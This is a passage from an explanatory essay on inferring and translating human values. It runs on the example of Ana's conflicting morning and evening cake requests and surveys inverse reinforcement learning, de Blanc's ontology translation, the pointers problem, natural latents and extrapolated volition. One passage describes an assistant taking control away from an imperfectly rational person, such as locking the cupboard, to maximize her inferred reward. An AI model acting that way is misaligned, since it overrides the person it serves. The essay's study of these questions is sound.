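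Their argument about reversed rewards needs much less. Any planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour can be replaced by the same reward with its sign reversed and a planner that seeks whatever the original one avoided. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by about two minus signs. So if the assistant finds the correct account of Ana, an account on which she wants the opposite will be about as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the absurd pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the most extreme pairs, but the reversed pair would still pass.

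Nobody would build an assistant that modelled Ana as backwards, but the reason for rejecting that model has to come from outside the data. It comes from what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

### Putting the mistake into the model

Economists who estimate preferences from choices have long added assumptions of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour depends on a person's rewards, beliefs, and how heavily they discount the future, and that different combinations of these can produce the same behaviour. Analysts often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. In a sport, where players presumably want to win, analysts can instead treat the reward as known and infer the beliefs.

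A natural assumption about someone like Ana is that she discounts hyperbolically, so an outcome t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. Suppose cake at eight in the evening is worth 10 to her, the next morning's regret is worth −16, each step is half a day and k = 1. In the morning, the cake is worth 10/2 − 16/3, or about −0.3, so she asks the assistant to withhold it. By evening it is worth 10 − 16/2 = 2 and she asks for it, so the same unchanging reward explains both requests.

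Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers a person's preferences from such behaviour. It models many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount the future, how randomly they act and whether they foresee their own lapses. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each one is, given what the observed person did.

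In one test, a simulated person walked through a small town to find a meal. They ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoided the doughnuts. A program that counted choices would conclude that they preferred doughnuts. The program being tested gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, because a detour makes sense for someone who expects to be tempted. Ana's morning request is like that detour, so the program would probably favour the craving reading.

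But it would do so partly because of how Evans and colleagues defined a preference. In their model, a person's preferences are what remains after the program removes the effect of discounting, so the extra pull of a nearby cake can't be part of what Ana wants. They defend such choices by comparing the program's judgements with people's. Of 50 people shown the three meals, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is close to the program's answer but also close to an even split. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority for later work.

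Economists make the same kind of decision more openly. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) considers someone whose preferences change between gathering information and acting on it. The earlier preferences seem the appropriate standard for the person's welfare if temptation caused the change, and the later ones if illness or parenthood did. To apply this to Ana, somebody has to decide which kind of change her preferences have undergone by eight o'clock.

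Even if we know that a person discounts hyperbolically, their behaviour may not reveal what they want. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe someone who buys a gym membership because the plan to exercise looks worthwhile, then goes home when it's time to exercise. It isn't clear whether exercising or going home is the best policy for this person, because the answer depends on when one asks. Skalse and Abate prove that for people who discount this way, behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct policy.

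### A slightly wrong model of error

An assistant that settles on the craving reading has a reason to lock the cupboard. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an agent trying to maximize an imperfectly rational person's reward can sometimes get more of it by taking control away from that person. If the reading is wrong, the assistant locks away something Ana wanted. So it matters how much damage an imperfect model of her errors can do.

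In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this on simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward. They gave the simulated people biases, such as short-sightedness or optimism, and had a program infer their rewards. When the program made the usual assumption that a biased person is rational with some random error, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. It often did much better than under that assumption when it had the right type of bias but the wrong strength.

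They also found that a bias can help an observer who understands it. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned well ahead merged the same way however much they cared about speed. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake instead, which revealed that preference. Similarly, if Ana had perfect self-control and refused every cake, the assistant would never learn which ones she likes.

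Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of that person can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward. Their proof relies on a contrived person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer saw. They also proved that, under a smoothness condition that excludes such people, the expected error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model. Roughly, the condition requires that if Ana already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads her to choose vanilla.

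In a test of the idea, ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft. The program had to infer the landing pad's position from their flights, though the players often crashed short of it because they misjudged gravity. As the program's model of the players improved, its estimate of the position improved steadily, with no sudden large errors.

This is encouraging when people agree on what would count as success. The experimenters knew where the landing pad was, and Hong and colleagues assumed that the data determine a unique reward. Their bound also depends on how much the model differs from the person *given the person's true reward*, which nobody can measure for Ana without already knowing what she wants. The smoothness condition can fail too, and they warn that anyone who then relies on the bound could make catastrophic errors without noticing.

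Other errors concern the person's situation more than their mind. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines observers who are wrong about which options someone had. If a shopper couldn't judge a cheaper product on its merits, an observer who doesn't realise this may conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. At worst, the observer's beliefs shift towards the opposite of the true reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who act badly at first because they are still learning. The paper proves that some inference methods work in this setting and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

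### From one value to another

People seem to learn about one another's values without watching every relevant choice. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) writes that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin surely values, such as their health. He suggests that an AI could do the same, because people value many things as means to other things. For example, someone who gets a flu vaccination usually values it because they value not having flu.

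His formula for the value of an outcome o is:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is what the outcome o is worth in itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much the person expects o to change the value they get from a further outcome xᵢ. Suppose cake is worth 3 to Ana in itself, a good night's sleep is worth 10 and a bad night is worth nothing. She believes cake lowers her chance of sleeping well from 90% to 50%. The expected value of her sleep then falls from 9 to 5, an impact of −4, so the cake is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to her overall. The assistant could work this out without seeing her refuse cake.

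The method should help with unfamiliar outcomes, which is the problem de Font-Reaulx designed it for. It is less useful for deciding between Ana's two requests, because it starts from some of her values, and those may differ between the requests. If by eight o'clock she cares half as much about sleep, the impact shrinks to −2 and the cake is worth 1. The method also doesn't rule out backwards Ana, since reversing all her basic values reverses all the derived ones.

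De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do when a want rests on a false belief. If cake has no effect on Ana's sleep, the assistant has to choose between what she wants now and what she would want if she knew this.

### Asking her, scanning her, or asking everyone else

Asking Ana is the simplest way to find out what she wants, but her answers are already in Christiano's table, because speaking is something she does. They become special evidence only if the assistant assumes that she is sincere and knows what she wants. This assumption is usually good, and it easily rules out the interpretation that she wants to eat gravel. But it doesn't settle which request to obey when she sincerely asks for different things at breakfast and at eight. The assistant could ask her at noon, but it would then need a reason to trust the answer she gives at noon. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's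 assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

A program could learn from examples how people make mistakes, instead of relying on assumptions. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. It can learn even from very poor demonstrations, provided that later behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. The correct reward is available in their robot tasks, such as reaching for a target, but somebody would first have to label Ana's evenings with the correct rewards. Chan and colleagues had seen this difficulty: experimenters who are wrong about which biases affect people's reports would stay wrong about those people's preferences.

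Brain data is more promising in one respect, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns behaviour alone. In another appendix, they imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but reading the program that produced it could show which is true.

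That works if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A brain has no labelled variables, so somebody has to work out which activity represents winning and which represents Bob. A scan might show that a craving signal rises in Ana at eight, while the signals that accompany pleasure don't. This would make a planner that ignores all rewards a much less plausible explanation of her behaviour. But it wouldn't settle whether the craving is part of what she wants or interferes with it, and the difference between wanting and liking makes that harder to decide.

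People still make these judgements constantly, and they often agree. Most would say that a smoker who keeps trying to quit wants to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A language model may learn many of these assumptions from human writing, which would be enough to dismiss backwards Ana and perhaps to recognise an eating disorder. The assumptions help less where people disagree, as they did about the doughnuts.

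If the perfect model covers other people as well as Ana, it also predicts which request her friends, her doctor and Ana herself would call the mistake. But these are predictions about what people will say, and the people may disagree. The assistant still needs a reason to treat one of their verdicts as what Ana wants, and more accurate predictions won't provide one.

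## How can a value be translated into a new model of the world?

The assistant already has a value that it used to decide which situations to prefer in its old model of the world, so it doesn't have to work out what Ana wants from scratch. If it could translate that value into the new model, it could learn psychology and still care about the same thing. Whether it should is a separate question, but it first needs a method for translating the value.

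In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) proposed a way to translate a value into a new model of the world. He imagined an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It can't evaluate any plan until it has translated its goal into the new model.

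An agent could avoid the problem if its goal concerned only its own inputs, such as the number on a reward channel, because these stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory. People build agents to change the world, and an input is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. For Ana's assistant, the input might be a camera image of her smiling.

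### From new states back to old ones

De Blanc used small models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to some state, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. The old model is O₀ and the new one is O₁. A utility function U gives each state of O₀ a number, and higher numbers are better.

He then looked for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. This direction may seem backwards, but it is the useful one. To value a new state, the agent finds the old state it corresponds to and uses the old number. Since the match may be imperfect, φ is stochastic, which means that it gives a probability for each old state. The translated utility, written U∘φ, is the average:

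U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o)

Here s is a new state, o ranges over the old states, and φ(o | s) is the probability that φ matches s to o. If φ matches a new state to an old state worth 10 with 70% probability and to one worth 0 with 30% probability, the new state is worth 7.

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wanted the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, meaning how actions lead from state to state and what the agent observes in each state. If the models are identical apart from the names of their states, φ should match them up exactly, and if they are nearly identical, the match should be nearly exact. He therefore added a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, although it may not be a true inverse of φ. He then looked for the pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other as well as possible.

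To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent can use that model directly, or it can translate the present state into the old model with φ, work out the result there, and translate that result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, the two predictions roughly agree. De Blanc made the same comparison in the other direction and also compared the models' predictions about observations.

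He measured disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) ln[P(i)/Q(i)]

P is the true distribution and Q the approximation. The divergence is zero when they are equal, and it grows as Q gives less probability to the things that happen under P. If Q rules out something that can happen, the divergence is infinite. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. De Blanc chose φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise this total:

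Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The matrix Tᵃ holds the probabilities of moving between states after action a, and A holds the probabilities of each observation. The subscripts say which model a matrix belongs to, and D adds up the divergences for every starting state. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra matrix in each observation term, so the dimensions don't match, but his prose describes A₀φ and A₁φ⁻¹.)

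### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end.

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allowed that, "stretching plausibility a bit", it might stop one cell short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

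He ran a simple search from ten random starting points and kept the best result. That result matched the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, the second cell to the old second cell, and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The translated utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which agrees with the intuition.

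De Blanc also observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds well for the ends of the corridor, but the middle cell of the five comes back as itself only 28% of the time and otherwise mostly as one of its neighbours. The error does no harm here because the agent doesn't care which cell between the ends it is in.

### Ana in four states

A similarly small model shows how the method handles a want. In the assistant's old model, Ana is either satisfied, which is worth 1, or not, which is worth 0. Complying with her latest request satisfies her and refusing doesn't. She looks pleased when she is satisfied and displeased when she isn't.

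The new model includes the time of day and the cake. Morning and evening alternate, and each time the assistant either complies with the request Ana makes then or refuses it. To keep the model small, treat her morning request as a request to have no cake around that morning. Complying then leads to an evening with cake or a morning without it, and refusing leads to the opposite. The best φ is the one in this table:

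| State in the new model | Ana looks | φ sends it to | Translated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening with cake | pleased | satisfied | 1 |
| Evening without cake | displeased | not satisfied | 0 |
| Morning without cake | pleased | satisfied | 1 |
| Morning with cake | displeased | not satisfied | 0 |

All of the divergence comes from the time of day, which the old model leaves out. If it is evening and the assistant complies with the next request, the new model predicts a morning without cake. The old model predicts only that Ana will be satisfied. When φ⁻¹ translates "satisfied" back, it has to divide the probability between the two states in which she is pleased, and the best division is half each. The true result therefore gets a probability of ½, which gives a divergence of ln 2. The same happens for all eight combinations of the four starting states and two actions. Everything else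 matches exactly, so the total is 8 ln 2, or about 5.55 nats.

No other pair of maps does as well. In the old model an action has the same result from either state, so those eight terms depend only on φ⁻¹ and add up to at least 8 ln 2. Any other φ would also get some of Ana's expressions wrong, which adds to the total.

So the assistant's translated value is to do what she asked most recently. It will serve the cake at eight, and it will clear it away at breakfast if she asks.

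Suppose someone thinks the assistant should side with Ana's morning self, and so maps both states without cake to "satisfied". The old model then predicts with certainty that she will look pleased on an evening without cake. She looks displeased, so the divergence is infinite. The map fails because it mispredicts her expression, and the calculation doesn't take into account her opinion of her own craving.

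The best φ stays the same if the actions are "bring cake" and "take it away" instead of "comply" and "refuse", and the old model treats each as equally likely to satisfy Ana. The total rises to 16 ln 2, because the old model now predicts less. The best φ still depends on Ana's expression. She looked pleased when she was satisfied in the old model, and she looks pleased in both of those states in the new one. De Blanc wanted goals about the world rather than about inputs, yet here the translated value is 1 exactly when the assistant sees a pleased face. This is largely because the old model tied Ana's satisfaction perfectly to her expression.

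No method that ignores names, as De Blanc required of φ, and gives a single answer can favour the morning request over the evening one. Swapping morning with evening and cake with no cake throughout the new model leaves all the transitions and observations unchanged, so the two requests have the same structure and differ only in their names.

A fuller model would break this symmetry, for example by including Ana's regret the morning after. But the regret would enter the total as one more thing to predict. It might change φ if the old model had made predictions about regret. Whether Ana stands by her regret or blames it on a silly diet would matter only if it changed what she did next.

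### Objections to the method

De Blanc called his method ad hoc, said it applies only to a certain class of models, and warned that large models would take too much computation. He hoped to get other people thinking about the problem.

In a forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives a different number when P and Q are swapped. That choice could matter in other cases, but it hardly matters in Ana's, because the right φ reproduces her expressions exactly and so scores zero on them under any sensible measure.

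The corridor is also an easy example. A blogger pointed out in *Ontological Crises* (2018) that people who write about these crises usually pick cases where it seems fairly obvious how the agent should resolve them. In a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), Rao Pärnpuu turned the corridor into a grid of four rows and four columns. The agent can still move only left and right, and its goal still applies because every row has a right end. Pärnpuu then made the top row one cell longer and put the agent in the second row. Now the agent can reach the end of its own row but not the rightmost cell of the grid, and it is no longer obvious what its goal requires.

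Pärnpuu thought that ontological crises are several different problems. The easiest have a bridge law, a statement that connects a term in the old theory to one in the new, as physicists connect heat to the motion of molecules. Cases are harder when many different states can realise the same thing, as different brain states can all be pain. De Blanc's φ can handle some of these cases because it can map many new states to one old state, as it does with Ana's two pleased states. In the hardest cases, the old and new concepts have no logical connection, even though both theories account for the same observations. For Ana, a bridge law would have to specify which psychological states amount to wanting cake, and people disagree about that.

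Translating a value into a new model can settle a moral question without anyone noticing. *ontology identification*, an article from the reference site Arbital, describes an AI that values diamonds and defines them by their carbon atoms. When the AI learns nuclear physics, the commonsense step is to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. But it also learns about carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds and has two extra neutrons. Even if the AI knows everything about carbon-14, it still has to decide whether a diamond made of it counts. The article compares this to deciding how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose brains have some but not all of the parts of human brains. Whether a craving counts as part of a want seems to be the same kind of question. The article also claims that nobody has even a candidate formula for such redefinitions, which is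 harsh on de Blanc's formula, though his covers only small models.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a more recent definition, similar to de Blanc's. In that paper, an ontology assigns a list of numbers to each thing it describes, one per feature. A linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ that turns the new list into the old one exactly, so that Ψ∘λ̂ = λ, where λ̂ is the new ontology and λ the old. If the new features are Ana's four states, "satisfied" is the sum of "evening with cake" and "morning without cake", so a translation exists, and it is the same as de Blanc's φ. Under both definitions, the translation is meant to recover the old concept, including whatever was wrong with it.

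### Where the old value gives no answer

So far the old utility function has assigned a number to every old state. In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Wei Dai doubted that people's values do this, even in the ontology they are used to. When he considers an outcome involving an unimaginably large number of people, his own apparent utility function returns "I don't know". He added that it might instead return an essentially random number, because the case is too far from any in which his judgements make sense.

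No choice of φ can supply a missing value. If φ matches a new state half to an old state worth 1 and half to an old state with no assigned value, the agent can't calculate the average because one of its terms is undefined. De Blanc suggested a related difficulty, that designers might give utilities for only some states of a single model and want the agent to extend them to the rest, but he didn't say how it should.

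The assistant probably has gaps like this. On most training days, the signs of what Ana wanted all agreed, and its shard learned to respond to the whole bundle. When she asks one evening for something she had told it to refuse, the old concept may not give a sensible answer. Dai's second possibility is the more troubling one because a neural network will still produce some level of activation, and the assistant would translate an accidental number as faithfully as a meaningful one.

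One of Dai's readers suggested comparing decisions instead of states. The agent would take a range of scenarios, weighted by importance, and look for a simple decision rule in the new ontology that approximates its decisions in the old one. This avoids some of the gaps, since an agent always does something. But the assistant used to do whatever Ana had last asked, so a rule that approximates its old decisions will probably also serve the cake.

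### Wants that refer to Ana's own model

De Blanc's agent has access to both models, but Ana's wants concern the world as she understands it, so the assistant also has to account for her model, which it can't inspect. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, called the resulting difficulty the pointers problem.

*The Pointers Problem* starts from latent variables, the quantities that a model infers because it can't observe them directly. Our eyes receive only light, and the brain infers from it that there are trees or that other people are happy. People mostly care about these inferred things. For example, they want their friends to actually be happy, and merely believing it isn't enough. So the inputs to a person's utility function are latent variables in that person's own model, and the person wants the true values of those variables to be good.

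But some of the variables may have no true value. Wentworth's example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist. This person would object to an AI that merely made them believe the ghosts were happy. In a milder case, Ana might turn down cake because she wants to rid her body of the "toxins" she thinks it contains. The assistant can't remove toxins that don't exist, and although it can make her feel cleansed, that isn't what she asked for.

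If the assistant uses Ana's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but if it uses its own, that model may not contain what she wants. Wentworth defined the pointers problem as finding which things in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and saying what "correspond" means. He thought this was the main conceptual obstacle to alignment, and harder than any problem about values themselves.

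Better information about Ana's behaviour doesn't remove Wentworth's difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that it's hard to infer what people want because their mistakes are unknown, but Wentworth's difficulty arises even for a perfectly rational person. Ana's choices depend only on her estimates, so they don't show what she would want if those estimates turned out to be wrong. Asking her to rank the assistant's possible actions helps only as far as she can foresee their effects. Some actions may not even make sense in her model of the world, just as genetic engineering would have made no sense to a premodern farmer.

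"What I want" is also a latent variable in Ana's model of herself. She infers it from her cravings, plans and past choices, much as her neighbour does. If she asks the assistant to give her what she really wants, she may be referring to something no more real than the toxins.

Wentworth thought some concepts don't fail in this way. The concept of a tree, for example, refers to a pattern that repeats all over the earth, and examining one tree tells you about the others. He expected that even an alien with a very different model of the world would notice this pattern.

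### Concepts that a better model has to keep

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem. It imagines two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but may explain those parts with quite different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows Bob's latent variable could work out hers, whatever Bob's is. If Alice is the assistant before it learns psychology and Bob is the assistant afterwards, the guarantee would mean that the old concept can always be recovered.

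Each agent's latent variable must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know that variable. For example, if a die has an unknown bias, early rolls help you predict later ones, but they don't help once you know the bias.

Alice's variable needs a second property, redundancy, which means you can work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. For example, you can tell a bicycle's colour from any small patch of its frame in a photograph. A natural latent is a variable with both properties. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, because you can work it out from any sizeable part of the gas, and distant parts are unrelated once you know the temperature.

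Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent. If X₁ and X₂ each reveal her variable, they share that information. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain the information too. A weaker condition would not be enough, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so Alice's variable has to be recoverable from each.

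The result also holds approximately. Uncertainty is measured as entropy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and asks which side came up more often in the first batch. Seeing only the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias is then uncertain by at most about 0.12 bits.

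### Is a want a natural latent?

Some wants come close to meeting the theorem's conditions. Suppose the assistant starts with no idea whether Ana prefers tea or coffee, and she picks her favourite nine times out of ten, independently each time. One morning's choice leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which she prefers, but five mornings leave only 0.04, and so do five evenings. By the theorem, any model that predicts the same choices and fully explains how her morning and evening choices are related can leave at most about 0.09 bits of uncertainty about her preference. So the assistant will still be able to recover "Ana prefers tea", however much psychology it learns.

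The cake example fails the test for an exact natural latent, which requires functions f₁ and f₂ with f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), so that the answer worked out from one part always equals the answer worked out from the other. Let X₁ be Ana's mornings and X₂ her evenings. If the assistant takes her requests at face value, it concludes from the mornings that she doesn't want cake and from the evenings that she does. Observing more days only makes it more certain of both answers.

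Mediation can also fail, because a person's preference may not account for everything that links his answers. The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study seem to have priced their bets by starting from the size of the prize. That habit would raise a student's prices for all the long shots together, so those prices would still be related even if we already knew which bets he preferred when choosing.

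Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee also requires the two models to make the same predictions, and their predictions about the cake differ. The old model predicted that Ana's morning request would still hold in the evening, and the assistant replaced that model partly because the request didn't hold. The guarantee therefore covers only what the old model already predicted correctly. It is most useful for wants like the tea, which were unlikely to cause a crisis anyway.

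Failing the test means that some equally accurate model exists from which the assistant couldn't recover the old concept. Translation may still be possible, because the assistant may never adopt that model. In the four-state example, it adopted one from which "satisfied" was easy to recover. If the test is passed, the theorem guarantees only that the old concept can be computed from the new model. An agent might never compute it or might stop caring about the result.

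The parts of Ana's want are better candidates for natural latents than the whole. If the assistant splits her mornings into two groups, it can learn from either group how firmly she opposes cake at breakfast, and the groups may be nearly independent given that firmness. So her morning resolve is plausibly a natural latent over mornings, and her craving is plausibly one over evenings. Any good model of Ana would then have to contain both.

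Her mornings and evenings may even share a natural latent, because f₁ and f₂ needn't be the same function. Suppose Ana passes a bakery on half of her days. On those days she asks in the morning not to be served cake, then asks for it in the evening. On the other days she doesn't mention cake at either time. The assistant can infer from either request that it is a bakery day. If nothing else links the two halves of the day, "bakery day" meets both conditions exactly, and every model that predicts her requests and explains the link between them will preserve it. But at breakfast the assistant can use it only to predict that Ana will ask for cake at eight that evening, which is no reason to serve the cake or to refuse.

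## What could "what she wants" be remapped to?

De Blanc's method chose a successor concept by comparing two models' predictions, and for Ana it chose her latest request. Someone revising their own values would more likely ask which successor is still worth caring about. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* answers that, by default, learning what a thing consists of shouldn't change how much anyone values it. The article lists "wanting and helping" among the values that may need rescuing, because people want different things at different times and experiments have exposed circular preferences.

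This is a recommendation about how to revise values. It doesn't predict that an AI will revise its values that way.

### Warmth and moving particles

The article's main example is heat. In it, people value warmth for its own sake, so they want the world to be warm and wouldn't be satisfied with merely feeling warm. Then physicists show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some people despair, because the universe turns out to contain only particles, none of which has a temperature, and their nerves have apparently been fooling them. Others reply that warm water still contains heat, which consists of moving particles as a sock consists of threads, so they transfer their old feeling about warmth to the new description.

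The despairing group accepts the same physics as the other group. According to Arbital, their claim that "there is really no such thing as heat" is a value judgement, even though it sounds like a discovery. The judgement is that heat is only worth caring about if it is a basic ingredient of the universe, and people can reject it without disputing any experiment.

Three agents might hold different views about warmth. A confused agent still has its old feelings about warmth, knows the new physics, and wants to reconcile the two. An indifferent agent has deleted its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back. A rescuing agent has transferred its feelings about warmth to moving particles and wants to keep them. The confused agent could become either of the others, and wanting to be consistent gives it no reason to prefer one, because both are already consistent. Arguments for valuing heat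 wouldn't persuade an indifferent agent, just as arguments for valuing paperclips don't persuade most people. So Arbital can only appeal to what the confused agent already finds sensible, such as the thought that it would be strange to end up valuing nothing.

A rescue also doesn't have to save every belief that people held about the thing they valued. Suppose they had thought heat was a fluid called caloric and had come to value the fluid. When caloric turned out not to exist, they could go back to their original feeling about warmth and attach it to moving particles, without needing to search for the nearest fluid-like thing. The idea that Ana has a single consistent ranking of all her options may be like caloric, a theory that economists added to the everyday notion of a want. If so, the assistant can drop the ranking and still care about what she wants. But her neighbour, who has no economic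 theory, also expects her wants to fit together, so at least some of the consistency seems to belong to the everyday notion.

Heat is an easy case because a single concept replaced the old one. Arbital also considers people who valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, then learned that the two are physically different. By default, they would go on valuing both. But the discovery might also change how they feel about one of them, and then it isn't obvious which one should keep the old value. Ana's assistant has a harder problem because Ana can't both have the cake and go without it, whereas a person can enjoy both chili peppers and a fire.

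### A discipline with the same problem

Welfare economists have had to revise much the same value. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain that economists traditionally judged policies by how well they satisfied people's preferences. This became a problem when evidence like Lichtenstein and Slovic's began to accumulate.

In a 1990 experiment, researchers asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Every student would go home with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. Owning a mug for a few minutes doesn't seem like a good reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is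 too low.

Thoma (2020) asks how economists can measure the welfare of people who choose inconsistently without being paternalistic. Economists haven't agreed on an answer, but their proposals include several of the concepts to which Ana's assistant could remap "what she wants".

A small calculation makes the candidates easier to compare. Let x be the share of evenings on which Ana gets cake. Call whatever produces her evening request the evening system, and whatever produces her morning request the morning system. Suppose the evening system gains 3x and the morning system gains 5(1 − x). Both the numbers and the single scale used to measure the two gains are invented.

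### The latest request

The simplest candidate is Ana's latest request. By the time the assistant could serve any cake, that is always her evening request, so x = 1. The assistant can apply this rule without a theory of her mind, and it never has to tell her that she doesn't mean what she says.

But under the rule, Ana cannot ask in advance for anything she will later resist. Her morning request is about the evening, so an assistant that discards it at eight defeats its only purpose.

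The assistant can also influence what Ana asks for. Infante and colleagues discuss an example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in which the director of a cafeteria knows that customers tend to take whatever food is at the front of the counter. She can't simply give them what they would choose for themselves, because that depends on where she puts the food. The assistant is in the same position when it unpacks the shopping, since Ana is more likely to ask for cake in the evening if it's on the counter than if it's at the back of a cupboard.

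Arbital imagines aliens with a similar difficulty. They have always treated their Hive Queen's commands as the standard of what is right, and believed that she knew everything. When they find out that she doesn't, they could go on accepting commands from a queen who merely knows a lot, or try to build a queen who knows as much as possible and follow her commands instead.

### What she would want if she knew more

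An AI that follows an imagined, better-informed Ana is following her extrapolated volition, which is what she would want if she knew more and had thought about it longer. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the standard example. A friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the fridge, but you find only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they could see inside the fridge.

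In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, "what she wants" becomes what she would want if she had more true beliefs, had considered more arguments, and knew herself better, perhaps with more self-control. The arguments have to be ones she would accept as valid, since a clever enough sequence of images might also change her mind.

The lemonade case works because your friend is missing a fact, but Ana isn't missing any obvious fact at eight o'clock. She has eaten the cake and regretted it many times, and she can describe the regret while asking for another slice. More information might still help if, say, she is wrong about what cake does to her sleep, but otherwise the answer depends mostly on what self-control means. If it means keeping to the morning plan, the extrapolated Ana never eats cake and x = 0. If it means resisting the guilt that makes her swear off cake at breakfast, then x = 1. Arbital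 acknowledges that self-control raises the question of "which parts of the self normatively get to control which other parts", which is the question Ana's case raised in the first place.

Extrapolated volition protects Ana from one kind of manipulation. It starts from the mind she actually has, so the assistant can't satisfy her volition by changing her into someone easier to please, just as a pill that made you want to murder people wouldn't make murder right. But Arbital says that what is right is fixed for each person by extrapolating from their mind *at a single moment*. The assistant can extrapolate from Ana at breakfast or from Ana at eight, and it needs some reason to expect the two results to agree.

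The candidates for "what she wants" may disagree even if she reasons perfectly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that informed preferences are a partial solution, suitable when a person's preferences change because she has learned something. But preferences also change when people drift, adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, or deliberately take up a new way of life. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so more information can't show which the assistant should follow.

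### Preferences with the mistakes taken out

Many behavioural economists would say that one of Ana's requests is an error. They work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning and treat that as the preference to satisfy, an approach Infante and colleagues call preference purification. Thaler and Sunstein, for instance, describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

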